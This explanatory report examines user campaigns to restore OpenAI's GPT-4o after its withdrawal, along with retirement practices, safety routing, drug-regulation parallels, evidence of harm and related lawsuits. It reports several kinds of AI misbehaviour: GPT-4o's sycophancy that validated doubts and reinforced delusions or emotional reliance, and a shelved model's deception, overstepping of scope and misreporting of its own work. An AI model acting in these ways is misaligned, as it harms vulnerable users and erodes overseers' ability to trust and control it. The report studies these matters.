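# User campaigns to keep AI models withdrawn for safety reasons, and how developers should respond

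## What does it mean to withdraw an AI model for safety reasons?

AI companies regularly stop offering older models, and most users move on to the replacements. But some users grow attached to a particular model and campaign for its return with petitions, posts and questions to the company's executives. The best-known case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, removed from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored within days and removed again in February 2026. Some users thought of it as a friend. Doctors had also linked it with psychotic delusions in users, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima, and OpenAI faced lawsuits over the suicides of ChatGPT users.

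A safety withdrawal means ending access to a model because of the harm it does or could do. Companies also end access because a model is old, expensive to run or little used, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell which reason applies.

### The app, the API and the weights

A language model's weights are the numbers set by training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model on suitable computers. The companies behind the best-known chatbots host their main models, which means they keep the weights on computers they own or rent and don't give out copies. Users send messages to those computers and receive only the replies, so the developer can end everyone's access at once. A drug company that recalls a medicine has to get the bottles back from pharmacies and homes, while OpenAI only has to stop running the model. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, it could not have withdrawn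 the model later, because other people would have had copies.

Switching a model off does not destroy it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can offer those models again. A campaign for reinstatement (renewed access after a withdrawal) usually asks for something the developer can still do.

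Most people reach a hosted model through a consumer app such as ChatGPT, where the developer chooses which models to offer. Programmers and other companies use the API, a programming interface that lets their own software call the model. A developer can remove a model from the app and keep it available through the API. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February and change nothing in the API for the time being. Anyone who could write a little code, or who found an app that someone else had built on the API, could still talk to the model. OpenAI gave notice only in October that it would shut down two remaining API versions on 14 January 2027, and even after a shutdown date some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity. Cloud companies also provide access to models, and some of the Amazon and Google services that carry Claude set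 their own retirement dates, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

The name "GPT-4o" also covers more than one model. A programmer can request a dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 or gpt-4o-2024-11-20, and expect the same weights each time. In the app, users see only the undated name, and the developer can change the weights behind it.

### Retirement, suspension and change under the same name

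Retirement is the scheduled end of access to a model, for whatever reason. Deprecation is the notice that retirement is coming, and a deprecated model still works. The notice normally names a successor model, a newer model that the developer offers in its place. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for its public models. OpenAI gives API customers at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three months for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for preview models.

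Developers mostly retire models to save money and computing capacity. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to the number served. The company retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying subscribers in the app and on request through the API. Users were fond of that model too, but Anthropic had no safety objection to it and, when it was released, had considered it the best-aligned model it had made. The company therefore had only the expense to weigh against users' wishes.

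A safety withdrawal can happen much faster than an ordinary retirement. OpenAI's notice periods apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". A developer can also withdraw a model in steps over a stated period, which is called a phase-out. Some measures stop short of removal. With legacy access, the old model remains available as an option after a newer one becomes the default. With restricted access, the developer supplies the model only to people who meet conditions such as an age limit or an identity check.

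Suspending a model stops access to it but leaves open whether it will return. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was suspended in 2026, and Anthropic now lists it as active.

A developer can also change a model and keep its name. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o so sycophantic, or ready to flatter and agree at the expense of the truth, that people began baiting it into absurd compliments for fun. OpenAI then went back to a version from March, and the name in the menu never changed. Few people missed the version that disappeared, but a developer could remove behaviour that users love in the same way, without setting a retirement date. Safety routing has a similar effect, because the developer's system automatically sends sensitive messages to a different model from the one the user picked. By October 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman took questions on a livestream, many GPT-4o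 users were already worried that new mental-health safeguards would take the model away from them while it was still nominally available.

### Stated reasons and other reasons

OpenAI gave two reasons for retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2026. Its newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that users had missed, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. OpenAI did not cite harm as a reason. But people briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials had said in internal meetings that they were dropping the model partly because they found its potential for harmful outcomes difficult to contain. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reported both accounts and made safety the central reason, which is somewhat more than the Journal's "in part" supports.

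The internal account is anonymous and second-hand, but it fits what Altman had said publicly in October, that the model "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want". The usage figure is a weaker explanation than it looks. A share of 0.1% could still be hundreds of thousands of people, and use was low partly because OpenAI by then offered the model only to subscribers paying at least $20 a month, who had to pick it from a submenu for each new chat.

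On the other hand, a company worried only about safety would probably not have left GPT-4o in the API, unless it thought the danger lay mainly in long personal conversations inside ChatGPT. When OpenAI did announce the model's removal from the API, it gave the same three months' notice as for GPT-4.1, which looks more like a routine retirement than an urgent response to danger. Both motives were probably real. The February removal is best described as partly a safety withdrawal, though the company presented it as an ordinary retirement.

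### Harm to the user and harm to other people

Some models are dangerous mainly to the people who want them. A user may develop emotional reliance, depending on a model for support or company so much that it damages the rest of their life. Or a model that keeps agreeing with a user may reinforce a delusion. The Journal's reporters thought GPT-4o was both popular and potentially harmful because it built emotional connection in a humanlike way, by mirroring and encouraging the user. If they are right, a developer cannot easily remove the danger without also removing what people loved, and the people at risk will include some of the model's strongest defenders.

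Other models are dangerous mainly to people who have never used them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them, even in well-defended systems. Given suitable tools, it could do this largely unsupervised. A model that helped someone make a weapon would be another example.

Consent matters to the first kind of harm. Adults often take risks with their own health, and there is a respectable case for letting them do so with a chatbot. Altman relied on this argument in October 2025, when he said that GPT-4o was harmful to some users but promised that paying adults would keep it, at least for the moment. However, a person in the middle of a delusion is badly placed to judge whether the model is reinforcing it, and a child cannot give this sort of consent. The harm can also extend to other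 people. At least one of the lawsuits against OpenAI concerns a ChatGPT user who killed somebody else.

Users can't consent to the risk of a cyberattack on behalf of its victims. A hospital that loses its records to an attacker never agreed to that risk, however many of the model's other users are responsible people who would accept it for themselves. Those users still lose something when the developer withdraws the model, and that loss matters, but it doesn't give them the right to put the hospital at risk.

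### Stopping a model before release

Developers can also stop a model before anyone outside the company depends on it. OpenAI had planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company regarded as high levels of deception and tended to go beyond what users asked for without checking back. In a fuller statement, she said it fell short in staying within scope and authorisation and in how it reported its own work to the user (Prokerala, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*).

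Faults like these could hurt either group. An agent that oversteps might delete its user's files or get into a stranger's computer. OpenAI had already disclosed that some of its agents had accessed US and Australian government websites in ways the company had not intended, though the reports did not link those incidents to GPT-6.1 Astra.

Shelving the model disappointed people who were looking forward to it and presumably cost OpenAI money. But no one had built a working routine or a friendship around GPT-6.1 Astra, so it had no users to defend it. The wait was also short. GPT-6.2 Astra was released seven weeks later, on 17 November, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks software releases.

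Developers cannot catch every hazard at this stage. A few weeks of testing can reveal deception and overreach, but emotional reliance builds up over months of conversation. By the time a developer can measure it, the model already has users who would object to its withdrawal.

### Why drugs are the usual comparison

Medicine has dealt with the same difficulty for much longer. A drug can help one patient and injure another, some injuries appear only after many people have taken it, and patients who feel that it works for them may fight to keep it. Lawmakers built the American system of drug regulation largely in response to harm. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (2013), Congress began requiring proof of safety before sale in 1938 and added proof of effectiveness in 1962, after the tranquilliser thalidomide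 had caused deaths and birth defects.

To get a drug approved in the US, a company generally tests it and sends the evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA considers a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its risks for the use described on the label, so a dangerous drug can qualify if the disease is bad enough. Under accelerated approval, the agency lets a drug onto the market early based on a stand-in measure of benefit, and can revoke the approval if later trials fail. For a hazardous drug, it can require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). The FDA's *What's in a REMS?* lists possible conditions, including special certification for prescribers and pharmacies, laboratory tests before each supply, monitoring, and a patient registry. The agency must normally offer a hearing before it withdraws an approval against the company's wishes. The grounds in eCFR's *Withdrawal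 of approval of an application or abbreviated application* include evidence that the drug is unsafe, new evidence that it is no longer shown to be safe, and a lack of substantial evidence that it works. If there is an imminent hazard to public health, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend the approval immediately and the hearing follows. The FDA can also ask the company to waive its hearing and withdraw the drug voluntarily.

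The comparison with medicines is closest for models that endanger their own users, since the person who takes a medicine usually bears most of the risk. Even then, a patient can accept a risk to herself, but her consent isn't enough when someone else could be hurt. For one drug that can cause birth defects, the FDA gives the example of combining a signed agreement between patient and prescriber with a negative pregnancy test.

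Drug companies, like AI developers, also drop products for commercial reasons. *Accelerated Removal* (Gaffney, 2024) mentions low margins, better alternatives, and companies replacing older versions with their own newer ones. The FDA has a procedure for telling these cases apart. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, when someone petitions the FDA about a discontinued drug, the agency determines whether the drug left the market for reasons of safety or effectiveness, and makers of generic copies can keep relying on the original approval only if it did not. When a company agrees to withdraw a drug over a serious safety problem, the FDA publishes a notice summarising the agency's and the company's views of the reasons. For GPT-4o, the public had OpenAI's announcement and what people briefed on the decision told a newspaper.

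## How did users get GPT-4o back, and why did they lose it again?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT the same day. During the launch presentation, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* by Wu (2026), an independent researcher. Many people had therefore grown used to it without choosing it.

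OpenAI removed seven other models along with GPT-4o. Each account lost the old models when it received GPT-5, and existing conversations reopened in the nearest new equivalent. OpenAI wanted to replace a confusing menu with software that picked a suitable model for each message. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that ChatGPT users had no deprecation period, while API customers kept the old models.

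Many users soon complained on Reddit. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* cites a post with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer accused OpenAI of a bait-and-switch and said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Other users missed GPT-4o for creative writing and roleplay, or missed a different model.

On 8 August Altman took questions on Reddit about the launch of GPT-5. An hour into the session, and just over 24 hours after the launch, he agreed to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to the $20 Plus plan, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI backtracks on plan to mothball old AI models after user outcry*. He wrote that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". That night he admitted that the company had "for sure underestimated" how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people.

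According to *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*, a post by the user Dana on OpenAI's forum, the model came back for some accounts on 8 and 9 August and then vanished again, and many Plus subscribers never saw it. VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* that on 12 August OpenAI put it back in the menu by default for all paying customers, including those on business and university plans. Free users did not get it back.

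Altman promised the same day, "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice." Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was a little more specific in an interview carried by TechYes, saying OpenAI would want to tell people when and how it would retire the model, "just like we do in the API".

### Picking GPT-4o and getting another model

OpenAI announced safety routing a few weeks later. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), it said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through a message before it answers. The switch would happen "regardless of which model a person first selected". In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models had applied safety guidelines more consistently and had been harder to manipulate.

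In late September users noticed that a different model was answering in their GPT-4o chats. Turley confirmed on the 27th that OpenAI was testing the router. In his statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, he said the system might switch models whenever a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", a broader trigger than acute distress. The router decided separately for each message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

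The Decoder described tests by a user called Lex, in which harmless personal messages and questions about the chatbot's persona also went to a stricter model. One person's tests cannot show how often this happened across ChatGPT, but they fit Turley's description, and much ordinary conversation is emotional.

Paying customers were furious. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and called the model menu "basically UI theater". These users had won GPT-4o back in August and now could not be sure they were talking to it. Their charge of secrecy was partly fair, because OpenAI had announced only a narrower form of the routing in advance and did not alert people in the chat when it switched models. On 3 October, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company began sending sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model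 that it had retrained to recognise distress. Users still could not turn the routing off.

OpenAI (2025) took audience questions at the end of a livestream on 28 October (the campaign's press release gives the date as the 29th), and so many concerned GPT-4o that Altman skipped some. He said the company had "no plans to sunset 4o", though he wouldn't promise to keep it until "the heat death of the universe". He conceded that OpenAI had handled the routing badly but defended its purpose, saying that people in a fragile psychiatric state could get worse with a model like GPT-4o and that OpenAI did not yet have the age checks it wanted. Asked whether adults could sign a waiver to escape the router, he said that verified adults would get a lot of flexibility, but that OpenAI would not do "the equivalent of selling heroin" even with a waiver.

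Another viewer asked whether adults would get legacy models back without the rerouting, and Altman answered "Yes". Campaigners later treated this as a promise. Altman was answering casually in a rapid question session, and "no plans" describes only what a company intends at the time. Still, a subscriber who heard both statements could reasonably have expected to keep GPT-4o for longer than three and a half months.

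In November OpenAI invited Reddit users to ask about GPT-5.1, which it presented as warmer and more conversational. The thread drew more than 1,200 comments and 1,300 downvotes within hours, and much of it concerned routing and the loss of GPT-4o as it used to be. People said innocent messages had triggered the routing, such as those about violence in a game of Dungeons & Dragons or those venting about work. The Decoder cautioned that this forum attracts unusually engaged users, and that most ChatGPT users never think about which model they have.

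### The second removal

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT in 15 days. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima, cites people briefed on the decision who said staff had discussed how to break the news respectfully. A week before the announcement, the company had made the default personality of GPT-5.2, the main successor model, more conversational. This time OpenAI kept to its date, and access then ended in stages.

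| Date | What ended |
|---|---|
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o in ordinary ChatGPT conversations |
| 17 February 2026 | chatgpt-4o-latest, the API version that followed the one in ChatGPT |
| 3 April 2026 | GPT-4o inside the custom GPTs of business, enterprise and education customers |
| 23 October 2026 | gpt-4o-2024-05-13, the original API version |
| 14 January 2027 (scheduled) | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 in the API |

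Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up with their own instructions, and organisations had built some of theirs on GPT-4o. The April date comes from OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The October date comes from *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), by the Chinese technology news site 量子位. OpenAI no longer lists that version among its upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that it ended on schedule.

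OpenAI's shutdown of chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February mattered to the campaigners because anyone who moved to the API afterwards got an older GPT-4o than the one they had been talking to. In March 2025 OpenAI had told developers that chatgpt-4o-latest was the version then running in ChatGPT, and that it planned to bring the same improvements to a dated model. Wu found that it had still not released that model by August 2026. The newest dated version is from November 2024.

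### How large was the campaign?

The campaign used the hashtag #keep4o. Wu collected 61,846 original posts carrying it on X between August 2025 and March 2026, though a single devoted user may have written hundreds of them.

The largest petition, which asks OpenAI to keep GPT-4o as an option in ChatGPT and the API, dates from April 2025, before the first removal. It passed 20,000 signatures after the January announcement and had 23,930 on 11 October 2026, according to 量子位. The Journal's February figure was also more than 20,000, but for more than half a dozen petitions combined, so the two counts don't quite agree. Both are far below the hundreds of thousands of people who may still have been using the model each day.

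Petitions to release the model's weights drew less support. One had 1,234 signatures on 14 February, the day after the removal, according to its organiser (Damore, 2026, *Open Source GPT-4o Petition*). Another, launched on 2 February, had 472 by October.

The campaigners also tried to cost OpenAI money. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), dated 10 February, threatened a "Global Cancellation Strike" from the 13th unless the company met the campaigners' demands by the night of the 12th. Some users posted screenshots of their cancelled subscriptions, but only OpenAI knows how many people cancelled.

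In the same press release, they called on the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, and the Senate banking committee to investigate OpenAI. They accused the company of luring subscribers with false assurances and then degrading the model to drive people off it. The organisers of *Open Source GPT-4o*, the petition behind Damore's update, instead asked supporters to file disability-law complaints with the Justice Department, arguing that GPT-4o had served as assistive technology for disabled people.

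On 28 February more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. They brought placards and several hundred paper cranes, and put up messages from users about how GPT-4o had helped them in daily life. The vigil was small, but the campaign's supporters live all over the world and most of its activity was online.

Users have since started the same kind of campaign to keep another ChatGPT feature. On 10 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire ChatGPT's standard and advanced voice modes on 11 December. *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) calls for keeping the standard mode and its nine voices available beside the replacement. Its case is based on habit, work and accessibility, and does not involve OpenAI's safety concerns about GPT-4o.

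### From "give it back" to "don't delete it"

In August 2025 users wanted the model restored. After the routing began, they also wanted OpenAI to stop substituting other models for it. Once the company had set a final date, some asked for the model itself. *Save GPT-4o*, the petition of 2 February, requested the weights and architecture under a non-commercial research licence. The movement's press release eight days later still listed restored access first, followed by the weights of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and a signed apology from OpenAI's leaders.

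In late July 2026 a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights organisation, asked OpenAI to publish the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits commercial use. It argued that OpenAI's safety report of August 2024 had rated GPT-4o low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. Those ratings concern harm to outsiders and have little bearing on delusion or emotional reliance, which were OpenAI's main worries about the model. The report also predated the March 2025 version by seven months. As a fallback, the coalition asked OpenAI to commit publicly to not deleting the weights.

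The latest proposal came on 7 October from a long-standing supporter who posts as BlueBeba. He wants OpenAI to adopt an archiving policy for retired models and to release GPT-4o's weights without the training data or methods. He compares releasing only the weights to serving a dish without giving away the recipe.

量子位 describes this history as a steady shrinking of demands. The demands did become less costly for OpenAI, since a company that publishes a model's weights doesn't have to keep serving it, but publication is the riskiest of them for safety. Once the weights were public, OpenAI could no longer route conversations to another model, enforce an age limit or reverse the decision. A promise not to delete the weights carries none of those risks, and Anthropic already makes one for its own models.

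OpenAI had not answered these requests by October 2026, according to 量子位. The closest thing to a reply came at the 2025 livestream, when Altman answered a question about the original GPT-4, an earlier model. He said OpenAI might release such models as "museum artifacts someday", but that GPT-4 was too big and not good enough to be a useful open model.

### What OpenAI gave as its reasons

OpenAI's retirement notice cited low use and improvements in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and did not mention safety. OpenAI said it had restored GPT-4o in 2025 because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It also said that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people used.

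The company had been much franker elsewhere. Shortly before the first removal, it acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes "[fallen] short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". Its description of GPT-5's safety improvements included a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. In October, Altman said there were "some real problems with 4o" and that OpenAI had not thought it healthy for minors.

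Some staff were harsher. On 6 November 2025 an employee who posts as Roon wrote that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon", then later deleted the post. Wu confirmed that Roon worked at OpenAI from the signatory list of an open letter that required proof of employment. The movement also says that another employee advertised a "4o Funeral Celebration" on a San Francisco beach for the day of the removal. These posts are evidence of what some staff thought, and they hurt people who were already upset, but they don't establish why OpenAI removed the model.

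OpenAI's earlier frankness weakened its position with critics. After hearing for months that the model was dangerous, users now read that it was merely unpopular, and many suspected that neither was the real reason.

### Why the first campaign won and the second lost

The two removals differed in several ways at once, and OpenAI has explained only some of them.

The best-documented difference is how much people used the model. In August 2025 GPT-4o had been the default for everyone, but six months later it was an option that only a small minority of users picked. When Altman restored it, he said usage would decide how long it stayed, so the February decision followed a test he had set in public. The routing, along with the limit to paying subscribers, may have helped keep use low.

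The campaign probably also lost its allies because fewer people were using GPT-4o, though this is an inference. In August, GPT-4o's admirers were complaining alongside people who missed other models, wanted higher usage limits or disliked having their software changed overnight. OpenAI dealt with several of those complaints within a week, and by February most of those people had no reason to protest.

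Differences in notice only partly explain why the August campaign succeeded and the February one failed. The lack of any warning clearly made the August backlash worse, and OpenAI's account of users needing more time supports that. But the 15 days given in February were hardly the "plenty of notice" OpenAI had promised. In May 2026 the company gave ChatGPT users 30 days' warning for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. The short notice angered the February campaigners and let them point to a broken promise, but they did not get the model back.

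The effect of the substitutes is harder to judge. OpenAI changed its newer models in response to the first campaign, and it says those changes made the retirement possible. The changes may well have satisfied people who mildly preferred GPT-4o, but they did not satisfy the campaigners, many of whom found the newer models cold or evasive. On 11 March, 26 days after retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI also retired GPT-5.1, one of the two models it had cited as improvements. Some users had already become attached to GPT-5.1, and the organisers of *OpenAI: Preserve Legacy GPT Models* want the weights of both GPT-4o and GPT-5.1.

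Lawsuits are a plausible cause of the second withdrawal, but there is no direct proof. Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, seven more cases followed in November, and by February a California judge had consolidated 13. Lawyers for the plaintiffs say their cases pushed the company to act, but they have an interest in saying so. The consolidation can't have prompted the January announcement because it came later, but the growing number of cases or the evidence behind them could have.

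OpenAI probably had a financial reason to restore GPT-4o in August. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reported that subscribers were cancelling when the company reversed course, and only paying users got the model back. Insiders also credited GPT-4o with large jumps in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025. By February, much less money was at stake. The movement's press release puts ChatGPT's total at about 800 million users, so 0.1% would be 800,000 people, worth $16 million a month if they all paid $20 and all cancelled. This rough estimate leaves out people who used the model less than daily. But the same press release puts OpenAI's losses at $13.5 billion for the first half of 2025, so the company could have afforded it even if every GPT-4o user had cancelled.

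Low use and low revenue can explain why OpenAI felt able to retire GPT-4o, but they do less to explain the timing. GPT-4.5 was also an old model with limited use, and Altman had said that it "costs a lot of GPUs", yet OpenAI kept it in ChatGPT until 27 June 2026, more than four months longer than GPT-4o. That may be simply because, as Altman had said, he wanted to keep GPT-4.5 until there was a much better model for writing. OpenAI also retired GPT-4.1, which had no comparable record of harm, on the same day as GPT-4o, so it may have been routinely removing old models. Most likely, falling use made GPT-4o easier to remove and worries about harm made OpenAI less willing to delay, but OpenAI has publicly stated only the first reason.

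## How strong is the evidence that GPT-4o harmed its users?

There is fairly good evidence that GPT-4o handled people in distress worse than the models that eventually replaced it. The evidence that it caused particular deaths or delusions is weaker, and much of it comes from pending lawsuits.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI has admitted to one serious fault in GPT-4o, the sycophantic update it rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

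OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. If a user says they plan to quit a steady job and put all their savings into a doubtful business, an enthusiastic reply may earn a thumbs-up within seconds, while the harm from bad advice appears months later and never reaches the training data. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said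 it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. The new version did well on standard tests of behaviour, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tried the new version on a small number of users, whose ratings, preferences and usage showed that they liked it. That should have been only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI had just trained the model on user approval. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

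A petition is also a measure of user approval, and the April episode is a reason to be careful with it, because an update can please the people who try it while making the model more dangerous.

However, the update is weaker evidence about the model that people later campaigned for. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished in about a day, so the worst version was live for less than a week. OpenAI reported no injuries from it. If GPT-4o caused the harms plaintiffs have since alleged, most of them probably came from versions that OpenAI considered acceptable at the time.

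### How many users showed signs of distress?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With about 800 million users, that is roughly 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two, with some people in more than one group.

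OpenAI produced these estimates itself. It wrote guides to what a worrying conversation looks like, asked outside clinicians to review them, and used its own system to find matches. When a condition is rare, even a low error rate can make most of the flags wrong. Among a million users, the system would flag 700 for psychosis or mania. If it wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, about 500 of those 700 would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty and warned that its estimates might change materially. The system could also have missed people whose messages gave no clear sign.

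Even if accurate, the figures would not show that GPT-4o harmed anyone. They cover all of ChatGPT, where GPT-5 had been the default model for more than two months. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are psychotic or suicidal in a given week, and some of them turn to a chatbot because they are already in trouble. Emotional attachment to ChatGPT is a partial exception because it can only develop through use, but it doesn't necessarily damage someone's life.

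### GPT-4o compared with GPT-5

OpenAI also compared the models' responses to these conversations, which is more useful for judging GPT-4o. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and marked each as desirable or undesirable. They found fewer undesirable responses from the version of GPT-5 released on 3 October than from GPT-4o. Separately, OpenAI used software to score that version and the 15 August version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each type.

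| Type of conversation | Reduction in undesired responses, October GPT-5 against GPT-4o (clinicians) | August GPT-5: responses meeting OpenAI's standard (software) | October GPT-5: responses meeting OpenAI's standard (software) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians' comparison is fairly good evidence that GPT-4o was worse than the October GPT-5 in hard cases, but it doesn't show how often GPT-4o went wrong in normal use. A 39% reduction could be a fall from 80% to 49% or from 10% to 6%, and OpenAI chose conversations likely to draw out bad responses. If it chose some because GPT-4o had failed on them, the comparison would also exaggerate the gap between the models.

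Clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of responses, but some of that agreement could be chance, since two people who each marked half the responses as undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time. The clinicians also belonged to a network that OpenAI had set up, whose members had helped write ideal responses as well as rate the models' answers. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its new model was better. The direction of the result is more believable, though, because a finding that GPT-4o did worse was awkward for a company that a bereaved family was already suing over that model.

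OpenAI's test scores complicate the case against GPT-4o. The first GPT-5, released in August, met OpenAI's standard in only 27% of the conversations about psychosis, mania and delusions, and OpenAI published no matching score for GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly. The GPT-5.1 system card adds that these are typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from past models. The 27% score shows that the first GPT-5 had serious weaknesses of the kind attributed to GPT-4o, though it doesn't measure how often the model failed in everyday use.

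In August 2025, OpenAI said that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental-health emergencies. If so, users who lost GPT-4o that month moved to a somewhat safer model, and the larger improvement came in October.

### An independent test

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the campaigners' complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They scripted the user's side of 14 conversations, eight about mental health and six in which someone treats the chatbot as a companion. One user had suicidal thoughts, and another was a lonely retiree coming to depend on the chatbot. Each conversation had ten user messages, which stayed the same whatever the model answered.

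The researchers ran each conversation five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini (a small reasoning model) and GPT-5-mini (a smaller version of GPT-5), which produced 210 conversations and 2,100 replies. A language model then scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities, using criteria written by a clinical psychologist. The overall score gives the most weight to crisis detection, which means noticing danger and responding appropriately. Another of the six qualities, advice safety, means avoiding harmful advice and leaving clinical questions to professionals.

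| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Overall | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

GPT-4o was the worst of the three models at noticing a crisis and the best at avoiding unsafe advice, and the differences on both measures were too large to be chance. The differences in empathy and in the overall score were small enough to be chance.

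GPT-4o had some alarming lapses that the averages don't show. In one conversation, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm describes being in acute distress. GPT-4o's average for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, and it failed to recognise the crisis in two of the five runs. GPT-5-mini never averaged below 7.8. With the lonely retiree, GPT-4o's score fell from 10 at the start to 4 by the eighth turn, while GPT-5-mini's barely moved.

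GPT-4o did clearly better in other conversations. In one about panic attacks, it scored 9.68 for advice safety, against 7.64 for GPT-5-mini. When a manipulative user pressed for unsafe medical advice, GPT-4o sometimes gave in but recovered, and it was the firmest of the three models about being an AI. A newer model can be safer for someone in immediate danger and still give worse answers to someone asking about treatment.

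These results support OpenAI's finding about suicide and self-harm, and the researchers had no funding from OpenAI. But no human experts checked the scores, and Michael Keeman founded the company that makes the scoring tool. The finding on empathy is the least convincing. All three models scored close to 9, so the tool's scores may be too high across the board to show a difference that users notice. The researchers also ran each conversation only five times.

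Keeman and Keeman tested GPT-4o through the API and list the model only as "GPT-4o". Unless they used chatgpt-4o-latest, they probably tested a version from 2024, before the spring 2025 changes that many campaigners loved and many plaintiffs blame. They also tested GPT-5-mini instead of the full GPT-5 that paying subscribers received. None of the 14 conversations was about psychosis or delusions, so the study provides little evidence on whether GPT-4o reinforced them.

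### What the lawsuits allege

On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Their son had died by suicide in April at 16. They alleged that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods and "pulled Adam deeper into a dark and hopeless place" (complaint, quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2025).

Seven more suits followed on 6 November, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative (Fortune, 2025). The three survivors allege that ChatGPT made them delusional, and two of them also allege suicidal thoughts.

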